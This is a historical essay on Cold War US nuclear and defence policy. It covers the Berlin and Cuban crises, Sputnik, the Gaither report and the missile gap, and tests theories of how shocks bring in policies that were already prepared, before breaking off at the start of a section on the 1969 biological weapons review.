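The analysts' influence on weapons policy was uneven. They clearly affected the guidance for SIOP-63, the ceiling for Minuteman and how SAC thought about its bases. They had much less to do with Polaris, the most secure U.S. second-strike force, which the Navy developed largely for its own reasons. Rowen and Wohlstetter recommended coded locks on nuclear weapons in 1959, and Kennedy ordered them for weapons in Europe in 1962, but members of Congress and weapons laboratories had pressed for them too.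 The case for the analysts' influence is weakest for the war plans. Rosenberg's account of targets, stockpiles and damage standards explains SIOP-62 without deterrence theory, and also explains why later plans changed so slowly.

The theory explains least about world politics. Gavin observes that the United States, with two oceans and weak neighbours, needed protection against invasion less than almost any other country, yet it built the most elaborate nuclear forces. A theory of how nuclear weapons protect a homeland cannot explain this, but American commitments to distant allies and the desire to keep those allies from building their own bombs can. The theory's defenders can fairly reply that no war between great powers has occurred since 1945, as the theory would predict. Gavin agrees that nuclear deterrence probably played the central role in this, although it would have done so whether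 or not presidents had read theorists such as Schelling.

Gavin nevertheless thinks Schelling had considerable influence on one actual use of force, the American bombing of North Vietnam. John McNaughton, a friend and protégé of Schelling's, was an assistant secretary of defense when the bombing began in 1965. The Johnson administration increased it in measured steps, hoping to change North Vietnam's behaviour without having to defeat its army, much as Schelling's work on coercion would suggest. Other advisers had reached similar conclusions without him, and Johnson also feared that heavier bombing would bring China into the war. The bombing did not stop North Vietnam from supporting the insurgency in the South.

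## What did the Berlin and Cuban crises change?

Schelling and Wohlstetter worked out their theories without having to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. In a rival account, leaders learned nuclear strategy by coming close to war, and the best evidence for this comes from 1961 to 1963. During the Berlin crisis, Kennedy found that his war plan left him few options between backing down and killing tens of millions of people. His administration turned to flexible response, the policy of having enough kinds of force to meet an attack at its own level. Eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct communications link, and within another two months they agreed to ban most nuclear tests. Leaders also seem to have become more careful. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, calls the Cuban crisis arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

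The dates fit this account well, but most of these measures already existed on paper before the crisis that supposedly produced them.

### Two ultimatums over Berlin

West Berlin lay about 100 miles inside East Germany, and its small Western garrison could not have held it against a Soviet attack. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to agree to make West Berlin a "free city" without their troops. In April 1959 the three governments set up a secret staff, Live Oak, under NATO's American commander, to plan for a closure of the access routes. Its plans ranged from sending a small convoy, to test whether the other side would use force, to sending a division. Eisenhower saw little point in preparing for more. He said publicly in March 1959 that the United States would not fight a ground war in Europe, and he continued to cut the Army. Khrushchev let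 the deadline pass, and American strategy stayed the same.

Khrushchev renewed the demand at Vienna in June 1961, with a December deadline. In July Kennedy asked Congress for another $3.25 billion, mostly for conventional forces, because he wanted "a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear action". In October he approved a sequence of possible responses that began with diplomatic and economic pressure, moved on to naval measures and a conventional attack, and ended with nuclear weapons. The nuclear stage also had steps, from a few demonstration strikes to general war.

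The two ultimatums concerned the same city and made nearly the same demand, so the crisis alone cannot explain why only the second changed American policy. The change of president and advisers explains more. Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff until 1959, had proposed a strategy he called "flexible response" in a book published soon after he retired. Kennedy brought him into the White House in the summer of 1961. By then, according to The American Prospect (1994), the president had lost confidence in the Joint Chiefs because of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which probably gave Taylor more influence. Soviet missile forces had also grown since 1958, however, and this may account for part of the difference.

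### A smaller first strike

Under the ground plans for Berlin, if Soviet troops defeated each larger Western force, the next step was the same massive attack, SIOP-62. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working for McGeorge Bundy, raised this with Taylor on 5 September in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961). He noted that the full attack was expected to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population, counting only deaths in the first 72 hours, and asked whether this was "an appropriate next step after the repulse of a three-division attack".

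Kaysen also worried about false alarms. Bombers in the first wave would fly for about six hours before reaching the line at which the president could still recall them. After returning to base, they would need eight hours before they could take off again. Commanders who knew that a recall would leave them weaker might be reluctant to admit that an alarm was false.

His alternative was a surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. An annex listed 88 aiming points: 46 at the bombers' home bases, 26 at staging bases where they would stop on the way, and 16 at missile sites. The staging bases could be bombed an hour later, which left 62 points for the initial attack. Of these, 21 were close enough to another target for a single aircraft to bomb both, so 41 bombers would be enough if all of them arrived. If a quarter failed to arrive, 55 would have to enter Soviet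 airspace. They would fly low, cross the border at many points, and drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of one another. The annex estimated Soviet deaths at between 500,000 and one million.

Much of this was guesswork. The annex called its figure for losses "quite arbitrary", and it left the missiles aimed at Western Europe to be hit in later attacks. Another annex estimated the whole Soviet long-range force at about 1,600 megatons under one typical set of assumptions. If 5 percent of that survived the raid, about 80 megatons would be left. McNamara's later figures for Soviet cities suggest that this could kill tens of millions of people, so even a very successful raid might have ended in catastrophe for the United States.

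Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, describes how the proposal moved through the government. On 19 September Taylor sent General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a list of questions that reflected the president's concerns. Taylor asked whether an attack could leave out cities, China or Eastern Europe, and whether a limited first strike was feasible. Kennedy also asked how quickly the Soviets could launch their missiles. Lemnitzer reported that crews on routine standby might need three hours, but those on alert with fuelled missiles would need only five to ten minutes.

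These times show a serious weakness in the plan. A 15-minute raid was most likely to succeed against an unsuspecting enemy, but Kaysen proposed it for use after a defeat on the ground in Germany, when Soviet crews would probably be ready. They may have been especially watchful for such an attack. Burr (2007) reports in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* that Soviet generals and defence officials recalled in later interviews that they had consistently feared an American first strike during a crisis.

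Lemnitzer answered the broader questions on 11 October. He thought SIOP-62 was far better than any earlier plan and said a more flexible plan required forces that could survive an attack. Burr concludes that this left Kennedy with no military alternative to the massive attack. On 17 October, Khrushchev dropped his deadline.

The crisis did produce analysis, including Kaysen's study and a Berlin war game that officials from the White House and the State and Defense departments played from 8 to 11 September. The Hoover Institution's *Berlin Crisis Game, 1961* describes the game as a test of how the United States should respond. But Kaysen was applying Kaufmann's idea of sparing cities, which McNamara had already heard in February, and the military did not turn Kaysen's version into a plan.

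### Flexible response in speeches and in plans

NATO formally adopted flexible response only in December 1967, the year after France, which opposed it, left the alliance's military command. In *The Myth of Flexible Response*, Gavin (2001) argues that American strategy in Europe had changed much less than American officials claimed. Keeping troops in Germany sent dollars abroad, and foreign governments could exchange those dollars for American gold. Worried about this drain, the Kennedy administration never committed to a serious conventional defence of Europe. Like Eisenhower's, it relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first.

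Hymans, Long and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable Review*, discuss a later book in which Gavin repeats the argument. One reviewer, the historian Leopoldo Nuti, agrees that American and NATO plans still relied on massive nuclear attacks after 1967. He thinks the alliance took almost another decade to complete the change, if it ever did.

Gavin's argument is stronger for the war plans than for the forces. Kennedy sent about 40,000 more soldiers to Europe during the Berlin crisis, and the Army went from 11 combat-ready divisions to 16 in the following years. The crisis, like the Korean War, brought money for conventional forces that some officials had wanted for years, but it did not settle what those forces would do once they started losing.

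The Soviet Union's gradual rise to nuclear parity with the United States may explain more of NATO's decision. Burrell, a lieutenant colonel who traced 25 years of the alliance's strategy, attributes its main changes to parity. The decision came in 1967, which fits parity better than it fits Berlin. But parity cannot explain why American officials were already pressing for the change in 1961, when the United States was far ahead.

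It is also unclear whether the Berlin crisis was an outside shock. Gavin thinks that without nuclear weapons NATO would probably have abandoned West Berlin as indefensible, and that the weapons gave the city a political importance far beyond its value. If so, American strategy helped cause the crisis from which Americans supposedly learned strategy. Joshua Rovner, another reviewer in Hymans and colleagues, replies that great powers have always clashed over unimportant places, such as Epidamnus, a remote town whose quarrels helped start the Peloponnesian War. He would rather ask whether nuclear weapons made the two sides back down sooner, and he thinks much of Gavin's own evidence suggests that they did.

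### The hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert privately promised that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

The two leaders had communicated dangerously slowly. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October took at least about eight hours to reach the State Department in full, and he had his final acceptance read over Moscow radio to save time. In December, at the disarmament talks in Geneva, American diplomats proposed a direct link. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June 1963. The "hotline" used a pair of teletype circuits because written messages were easier to translate accurately than speech.

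Others had suggested such a link before the crisis. Schelling was an early advocate, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, campaigned for one from 1960. The disarmament plan that the United States presented in April 1962 also called for faster communication between governments, but as a minor item in a very ambitious plan. The crisis made slow communication a practical problem that both leaders had just experienced. Without it they might well have agreed to a link eventually, but it is hard to see why they would have done so by June 1963.

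The test ban had a longer history. In April 1954, Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a halt to testing after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended their tests from late 1958 until the Soviets resumed in September 1961. Negotiators could not agree on how to verify a complete ban, because underground explosions can resemble small earthquakes and the Soviet government regarded frequent inspections as spying. Eisenhower therefore suggested in 1959 that they start by banning tests in the atmosphere. On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the Cuban crisis, the United States and Britain presented a draft treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the Soviet government rejected.

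The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the same three places. The treaty's terms therefore did not come from the crisis, but the crisis probably made both leaders more willing to sign. In a speech at American University in June 1963, Kennedy said that nuclear powers must avoid forcing an opponent to choose between a humiliating retreat and nuclear war, an obvious reference to Cuba.

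Khrushchev had reasons besides fear to accept in July what he had refused the previous August. His quarrel with China was getting worse, and a treaty with the West would isolate the Chinese government, which was preparing its first nuclear test. Trachtenberg sees the treaty as a step toward keeping nuclear weapons out of West German hands, a Soviet aim long before the Cuban crisis. These explanations are compatible, but they make it hard to tell how much fear contributed to Khrushchev's change of mind.

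### Locks before the crisis

The coded locks, or permissive action links, that Kennedy ordered for nuclear weapons in Europe show why timing alone cannot establish that a crisis caused a policy. In 1958 Fred Iklé and two colleagues at RAND studied how an accident or a disturbed or disobedient officer might set off a nuclear weapon, and how to make this less likely. Late in 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very few Americans guarding them. Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962.

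This was four months before the Cuban crisis. If the crisis had come that spring, historians would probably describe the locks as one of its lessons, and the explanation would sound reasonable. The evidence that the crisis led to the hotline and the test ban is stronger, but it also rests partly on the order of events.

Locks on nuclear weapons were not yet in general use when the Cuban crisis began. On 22 October Kennedy was worried enough about the Jupiter missiles in Turkey to have the Joint Chiefs remind the missile crews not to fire without his order. Even so, the crisis did not lead the government to put locks on every weapon, and the Navy's nuclear weapons remained without them for the rest of the Cold War.

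### What stayed the same

The war plan kept its old pattern into the 1970s, even though Kennedy had spent the Cuban crisis trying to avoid a nuclear war. A note with Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) dates the start of SIOP-63, a version of the plan, to August 1962, somewhat earlier than other accounts. By either date, officers had written it before anyone in Washington knew about the missiles in Cuba.

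American officials could not learn from some of the most important facts about the Cuban crisis at the time because they did not know them. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) describes how American ships dropped depth charges on 27 October to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine's captain thought a war had begun and ordered the crew to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a more senior officer who happened to be on board, refused his consent. American officials did not know about this for decades. They also did not know that the Soviets already had about 158 nuclear warheads in Cuba, roughly 80 of them for cruise missiles that could have struck an invading force.

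Many people also credit the crisis with the Soviet missile build-up of the later 1960s, which brought the Soviet Union level with the United States in intercontinental missiles by about 1970. Soon after the crisis, Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, told an American negotiator that the Americans would never be able to do this to his country again. The dates only partly support the link to Cuba. The Soviet government authorised the heavy SS-9 missile in April 1962, before the crisis, but approved the lighter SS-11, which it later deployed in the largest numbers, in March 1963. Cuba may well have increased the scale of the programme, but it did not start it, and Khrushchev's successors made many of the decisions about numbers after removing him in 1964.

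A Pentagon history of the arms competition, which Austin Long quotes in Hymans and colleagues, reaches the similarly cautious conclusion that neither superpower had built its strategic forces "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other. This allows for some reaction, but it does not support the claim that a humiliation in October 1962 alone produced the arsenal of 1970.

### Did superiority win?

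Officials in Kennedy's administration disagreed about why the Cuban crisis ended well. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, believed American nuclear superiority had made the Soviets back off. In 1982 six other officials, including McNamara and Bundy, denied that it had been decisive. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has turned Dillon's view into a theory that a state with a stronger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run a higher risk of one. The weaker state will therefore usually give way first, unless the crisis ends in disaster. Kroenig supports this with mathematical modelling and four cases: Cuba, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil.

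Preble and Ruiz, writing for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, re-examine the same four cases. They use recordings, letters and declassified memoranda to reconstruct what leaders thought at the time. They do not count wins and losses, because they think each crisis was too particular to serve as a data point.

Preble and Ruiz have strong evidence on Kennedy. On the first day of the discussions he said the Soviets already had "enough to blow us up now anyway". He later told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been a substantial deterrent to him. On 27 October he said that any rational person would think it fair to trade the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, although Bundy warned that this would destroy the allies' trust. Preble and Ruiz point out that Dillon did not know about the trade when it was made. They object that Kroenig discounts the 1982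 statement as partisan but does not apply the same standard to Dillon, a Republican.

Preble and Ruiz are less convincing about Khrushchev, who also had to decide whether to back down. American superiority could have frightened him even if Kennedy found it useless. They quote a note in which Khrushchev claimed success because he had obtained the promise not to invade Cuba, but he had strong reasons to describe the outcome that way. They also limit their argument to deterring attacks on a country's own territory. American superiority was supposed to protect allies, which was at issue in both Berlin and Turkey. Long argues in Hymans and colleagues that later presidents kept buying counterforce weapons for this reason. Soviet officials said after the Cold War that these weapons could have greatly limited their retaliation.

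The study's conclusion is also broader than its method allows. If four crises are too particular to support a general law that superiority helps, they also cannot show that it never helps.

The border conflict of 1969 shows the difficulty. Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol in March, killing 31, and over the summer Soviet officials hinted to several governments that they might attack China's nuclear installations. China agreed to talks in September. Kroenig counts this as a rare success for nuclear threats. Preble and Ruiz reply that China conceded no territory and that the talks dragged on for two decades. They say the Soviets only got China to do what it was already inclined to do, yet they acknowledge that China had been resisting talks. The threats seem to have achieved a little. They also frightened Chinese leaders into putting their nuclear forces on full alert in October, which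 increased the danger of an accidental launch.

Preble and Ruiz's strongest point is that a government can learn the wrong lesson from its own crisis. Kennedy hid the Turkish part of the bargain from most of his officials, including Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who became president a year later believing that firmness alone had worked. Bundy later admitted that he and the others who knew had misled their colleagues and successors into thinking "that it had been enough to stand firm". Kennedy may have learned to compromise from coming close to war, but many other people drew the opposite lesson because the deal was kept secret.

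Other crises had little visible effect on later doctrine. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, American commanders' plans assumed early use of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower insisted on preparing to fight with conventional weapons first, but massive retaliation remained official policy.

In October 1973, near the end of the Arab-Israeli war, Brezhnev suggested that the Soviet Union might send troops to the Middle East on its own. Kissinger and other senior officials put American forces, including nuclear forces, on a higher alert worldwide. Kroenig thinks American nuclear superiority helped deter Soviet intervention. Preble and Ruiz find no evidence for this, and say the alarm came partly from a mistaken report that Soviet nuclear weapons were on their way to Egypt. In January 1974, less than three months after the alert, Nixon approved new guidance for limited nuclear attacks,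 but a Pentagon panel had begun work on it in 1972.

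## Why do shocks so often bring in plans that already existed?

Nitze's team had finished NSC 68 before the Korean War, and Schelling and others had asked for a hotline before the Cuban crisis. The American political scientists John Kingdon and Jeffrey Legro have tried to explain why governments so often respond to a shock by adopting an older plan. Both think that this kind of change requires both an event and a prepared idea. They disagree about what the event does, and therefore about what happens when no idea is ready.

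### Windows and replacements

Kingdon based the theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on about 250 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He found that problems, proposals and politics developed separately most of the time. Officials noticed problems through statistics, complaints or disasters. Specialists worked on proposals for years, often before there was a problem for them to solve. Politics changed with elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics change, and advocates then have a short time to attach a ready proposal to the problem and get it passed.

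A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue to the top of a government's agenda. Kingdon thought such events seldom did this alone and usually strengthened a worry officials already had. He also thought a proposal would be taken up only if it looked technically workable, fit the values of the people deciding, and had a cost they could accept.

In *Rethinking the World* (2005), Legro studies the broader ideas that guide a country's dealings with the rest of the world. He splits change in these ideas into two steps. First the old idea collapses, which happens when a country has followed it and the results are much worse than people expected. If the country had departed from the idea before things went wrong, the failure makes the idea look better. Then people have to settle on a replacement. For the replacement to last, one alternative must already have strong support,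 and its early results must seem good. Legro uses this to explain why Americans went back to avoiding alliances after the First World War but not after the Second.

If no proposal is ready when a shock comes, Kingdon would expect hearings and speeches until attention moves elsewhere and the window closes. Legro would expect people to lose faith in the old idea and then return to it because they have nothing better. Policy might look the same five years later in either case, but letters and memoranda from the time should show whether officials ever doubted the old idea. Legro also expects little change after a shock when several strong replacements compete, because critics who think the old policy failed can't agree on what to do next. Kingdon, by contrast, treats many competing proposals as normal.

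### What was under way before Sputnik

On 27 March 1954, Eisenhower told a group of scientists that modern weapons made it easier for a closed society to prepare an attack in secret. According to the historian R. Cargill Hall's *Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then assembled the Technological Capabilities Panel, which reported on 14 February 1955. The panel recommended that the National Security Council recognise the Air Force's intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) as "a nationally supported effort of highest priority", as quoted by the Air Force Historical Foundation. It also recommended missiles with a range of about 1,500 miles, faster work on a line of warning radars across the Arctic, and a small scientific satellite.

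Much of this was already in progress. The Air Force already had an ICBM programme. In November 1954, while the panel was still working, Eisenhower had approved the U-2, a spy plane that could fly above Soviet fighters. The panel's intelligence group had urged him to build it but kept it out of the written report. RAND had been studying satellites since 1946. In March 1954 its engineers described one that would photograph the Soviet Union by television and send back 30 million pictures a year, about as many as the Air Force's photographic archive had gathered in the previous twenty-five years.

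The scientific satellite had a legal purpose. An aircraft that flew over another country without permission broke international law, but nobody had established whether a satellite did. If a harmless satellite went first and no government objected, photographic satellites could follow. Donald Quarles, the Pentagon's head of research, worked this reasoning into a draft policy, the National Security Council's *U.S. Scientific Satellite Program* (1955), better known as NSC 5520. It provided for a launch during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme planned for July 1957 to December 1958, as long as the work did not delay missile development. Eisenhower approved it on 27 May 1955. The White House announced the satellite that July in *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (Hagerty, 1955), which presented it as an American contribution to science.

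These decisions support the view that governments can plan without a public crisis. Eisenhower had private reasons for alarm, including the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953, but voters were not demanding satellites. Quiet approval brought little urgency, however. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* records Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, complaining on 4 August 1955 that new projects could never be stopped once started. The council gave his department until December to report on the 1,500-mile missile. Eisenhower wanted a few long-range missiles "as a threat, but not 1000 or more". He gave the ICBM top priority that September.

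The satellites fared worse. By May 1957 the estimated cost of Vanguard, the scientific satellite programme, had risen from $20 million to $100 million, and Wilson was telling colleagues that satellites had too many promoters and no bankers. In November 1956 Quarles had forbidden the Air Force to build even a mock-up of its photographic satellite, because no military satellite was to reach orbit before a scientific one. He lifted the ban in September 1957, but by then new spending limits had reduced the work to little more than studies.

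### What Sputnik caused and what it accelerated

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It surprised the American public far more than the government. Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), had told Quarles on 5 July that the Soviets could probably launch a satellite that year and would want to be first. In June a committee had drafted a statement for the president of the National Academy of Sciences to make if the Soviets succeeded. The Soviets launched a second Sputnik, carrying a dog, on 3 November, and on 6 December the first attempt to launch a Vanguard satellite ended in an explosion on the pad.

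| | Before Sputnik | After Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | Top priority since 1955, with 80 planned | About 130 approved in 1958 |
| Scientific satellite | Approved in 1955, using a Navy rocket | Army rocket added as a backup, successful in January 1958 |
| Photographic satellite | Air Force requirement of 1955, held to studies | More money, and earlier launches using a smaller missile |
| Running the space programme | Divided among the armed services and the National Science Foundation | ARPA from early 1958, NASA from October 1958 |
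| Nationwide fallout shelters | Under study | Recommended in November 1957, not funded |

In the first three rows, Sputnik accelerated work that already existed. The Army had offered in 1954 to launch a satellite on one of its own rockets, but lost to the Navy. Once it had permission, it put a satellite in orbit in less than three months, which it could not have done without the earlier preparation. Killian had refused to support RAND's photographic satellite, which he regarded as a "peripheral project". He changed his mind after Sputnik, when he had become Eisenhower's science adviser. The Eisenhower Library connects that post with a public crisis of confidence and the services' competition for missiles.

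Sputnik also set the precedent for satellite overflight that American officials had sought through NSC 5520. The Soviet satellite passed over the United States and many other countries, and no government protested.

The effect on priorities is easy to overstate. Gleason's *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting* records that on 22 January 1958 Eisenhower gave the highest national priority to a list of seven entries: four kinds of long-range missile, missile defence, the scientific satellites and any other satellite that the defence secretary considered important. The ICBM, which already had top priority, now had to share it with the other programmes.

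New institutions are the best evidence that Sputnik had an effect. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a Pentagon office that took temporary charge of all American space projects, was issuing orders by March 1958. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) then took over the civilian projects. Paul Dembling, a government lawyer, drafted the NASA bill in January and February 1958, Eisenhower signed it on 29 July, and the agency opened on 1 October. Hall notes that some scholars think Congress forced NASA on a reluctant president.

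NASA fits neither theory neatly. The bill was written after the shock, so both Kingdon and Legro would have given it poor chances. It probably passed because the second Sputnik and the Vanguard explosion kept Congress interested for months, and because much of the organisation already existed. Dembling worked for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research body founded in 1915, and NASA took over its laboratories and staff. In a crisis, an organisation that can quickly write a plausible plan may be nearly as useful as a finished plan.

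Some finished or half-finished plans were not adopted. In 1958, Air Force officials proposed orbiting bombers and military bases on the moon to Congress, but Hall says that few people who weren't already frightened by Sputnik supported these ideas.

### The Gaither report

The National Security Council ordered the Gaither study on 4 April 1957, six months before Sputnik, to help it judge proposals for fallout shelters, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The report can look like a response to Sputnik because Eisenhower received it 34 days after the launch. The group was formally the Security Resources Panel, but people called it the Gaither committee after its first director, H. Rowan Gaither. He fell ill in September, and Robert Sprague, who had also worked with Killian's panel, replaced him.

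More than ninety people took part. They decided early that they would not try to invent anything and would draw on studies that others had already made. The Security Resources Panel (1957) went well beyond shelters, though, and gave its highest ratings to measures for protecting and enlarging the nuclear force:

- getting perhaps 500 of Strategic Air Command's aircraft off the ground within the warning time available
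- dispersing the bombers, sheltering them and defending their bases
- raising the planned number of ICBMs from 80 to 600, and of shorter-range missiles from 60 to 240
- speeding up the Polaris submarine missile and hardening ICBM bases
- strengthening American and allied forces for limited wars

The panel priced these measures at $19 billion over five years. A second group, which included nationwide fallout shelters and better air and missile defences, would cost another $25 billion. Together they would add an average of $8.8 billion a year, or 23 percent, to a defence budget of $38 billion.

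The first two items were already in Wohlstetter's reports, but officials were more receptive to them after Sputnik. Eisenhower approved more alert aircraft, more dispersal, a radar system to detect missiles and faster work on Polaris. He did not approve 600 ICBMs in 1958, and he refused to build shelters across the country. His government limited itself to shelter research, advice to householders and a few prototypes.

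The shelters are a useful test because a complete proposal was available when the public was frightened. The panel could find no other defence likely to save more lives for the same money. People who survived the blast would have one to five hours to reach a fallout shelter, so the idea was at least workable in theory. But the full programme would have required higher taxes, more debt and slower work on highways, and Eisenhower cared a great deal about all of these. Kingdon's condition about acceptable cost explains the proposal's defeat quite well. The proposal survived, however, and in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy asked Congress for money to find and stock shelter space in existing buildings, and got it.

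Legro's theory is more helpful for explaining why Eisenhower's overall strategy changed so little. Sputnik embarrassed the administration, but the administration's critics wanted different things, including more missiles, shelters and a larger army. No single alternative had enough support to replace Eisenhower's strategy of relying on nuclear retaliation and limiting the budget. A simpler explanation is that Eisenhower believed in his strategy and was president for three more years. The two explanations are hard to separate because critics had to persuade Eisenhower or wait for his successor.

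### The missile gap

The Gaither panel warned that the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs by 1959, and that American bombers would be almost completely vulnerable to them. This became the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviets were about to have far more long-range missiles than the United States. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that relies on Daniel Ellsberg's memoir, puts the height of the alarm in the summer of 1958. The Air Force and the CIA then thought the Soviets would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps by 1959.

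The estimates were based mainly on what Soviet factories could produce. The panel had admitted that the United States had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, and had urged the government to take risks to get more. U-2 flights covered only part of the country and ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. Better evidence came from Corona, a satellite that dropped its film back to earth in a capsule, beginning in August 1960. Corona had grown out of the Air Force programme that Quarles had held back and the government had revived after Sputnik.

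The new evidence led to a much lower estimate in September 1961 of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. Ellsberg remembered a figure of four missiles, all at one site, against about 40 American ones. Khrushchev had boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, but he had decided not to build his first ICBM in large numbers. According to an intelligence estimate from the early 1960s, which the Office of the Historian has published, Soviet long-range forces would be far more capable against Europe and Asia than against North America.

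By then the supposed gap had helped to justify several programmes. In December 1957 the United States offered its allies medium-range missiles, partly to cover the years before ICBMs were ready. That offer led to the deployment in Turkey of the Jupiters that Kennedy later traded away. The Air Force hurried its early ICBMs, Atlas and Titan I, into service and retired them all by 1965. In March 1961 Kennedy asked for ten more Polaris submarines and double the capacity to build Minuteman missiles, even though McNamara had told reporters in February that he saw no gap. The government did not cancel these increases in response to the September estimate.

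*Are you really in a race?* concludes that the false alarm plausibly brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by about five years. That estimate seems too high for development. Atlas had top priority two years before Sputnik, and the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957, before the United States had a successful full-range test. The claim is stronger for stockpiling, but Kennedy's advisers wanted Polaris and Minuteman partly because they would be hard to destroy, which would have been a good reason to buy some of them whatever the Soviets had.

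The Gaither panel's advice on protecting bombers was sound whether the Soviets had 20 missiles or 500. Its advice to buy 600 ICBMs depended much more on the estimate of Soviet missiles, because the panel meant the ICBMs to match the force it expected the Soviets to build. Both recommendations came in the same report, when the estimate was hardest to check. A shock favors plans that are ready, and nobody had prepared an equally detailed plan for the possibility that the Soviets were not racing to build missiles.

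Eisenhower's caution limited the cost. Hall says Eisenhower knew the charges of a missile gap were false but would not answer them, in order to protect the U-2. "Knew" is probably too strong, because the aircraft had left much of the Soviet Union unphotographed. He was right to doubt the higher estimates, but he could not tell the public why, and Hall thinks the issue may have lost Richard Nixon the 1960 election.

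### Seeing a window in advance

A sceptic can object that we can identify Kingdon's windows only afterwards, by whether a proposal passed. A failure can then mean either that the window was closed or that the proposal was not ready. The fallout shelters could be explained either way, and a theory that fits every result cannot explain why one occurred rather than another. Legro has a similar problem with replacements that "seem to work", because historians who know that an idea lasted tend to find early signs of its success.

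The best reply is to identify the window without looking at which proposals succeeded. Thomas Birkland did something like this in *After Disaster* (1997), where he defined focusing events by features such as suddenness and harm, then measured how far they changed the agenda in Congress. By that standard, a window plainly opened in the autumn of 1957. A Senate subcommittee began a long inquiry into missiles and satellites that November, before anyone knew what would come of it. A researcher can then compare the proposals that succeeded with those that failed, and ask whether cost and feasibility, which people could judge at the time, distinguish them. They do so fairly well for the Army's satellite, the shelters and the moon bases. Kingdon also pointed out that some windows, such as a new presidency or the yearly budget, open on schedule.

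People had even predicted the reaction to Sputnik, in general terms. A 1949 RAND conference considered the psychological effects of a satellite, and NSC 5520 expected "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for the first country to launch one. Neither foresaw the scale of the alarm, and it seems unlikely that either theory would have helped. The Soviet ICBM test in August 1957 was the more serious military development, but it caused far less alarm.

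## Can a policy review settle strategy without a crisis?

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses and other organisms to spread disease. Nobody had attacked the country with them, and he asked for nothing in return. His administration had ordered a study in May, and he chose one of its options. The opposite seems to have happened in 1958, when Eisenhower declined to build fallout shelters although the public was frightened and a plan was ready.

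### A programme without a policy

The programme began during the Second World War. A U.S. Army history divides the following decades into phases that match the military concerns of the day: expansion during the Korean War, "limited war" after 1959 and counterinsurgency in the Vietnam years. The Army apparently kept finding new purposes for much the same work.

By 1969 the US biological weapons programme was small. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the main report of the review, put its cost at $36.4 million a year, well under a thousandth of the defence budget, with $29.4 million of that going to research. The armed forces had eight aircraft sprayers for biological agents, no missiles to carry them and no large stock of agents in powdered form. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* nevertheless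 describes the programme as having reached fruition after 25 years. Both descriptions can be right, because the Army had developed and tested the agents without buying the means to use them on a large scale.

The United States had not settled what its chemical and biological weapons were for. In 1943 Roosevelt had promised not to use poison gas first, and to retaliate in kind if an enemy did. Under Eisenhower's national security policy of August 1959, the country would be prepared to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they made its forces more effective, if the president agreed. The Kennedy administration rescinded that policy in January 1963. In 1966 McNamara proposed a rule under which the president did not expect to use lethal agents first, but might authorise incapacitating ones, meant to make people ill without killing them. The United States had also signed but not ratified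 the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession.

Officials had tried to fix this before. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) recorded that the State Department proposed a review of the whole field in November 1963. The Defense Department circulated a draft policy in December 1964, and the State Department circulated another in May 1965. ACDA complained that both drafts paid too little attention to the danger of such weapons spreading to more countries. Neither draft produced a national policy.

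### The review

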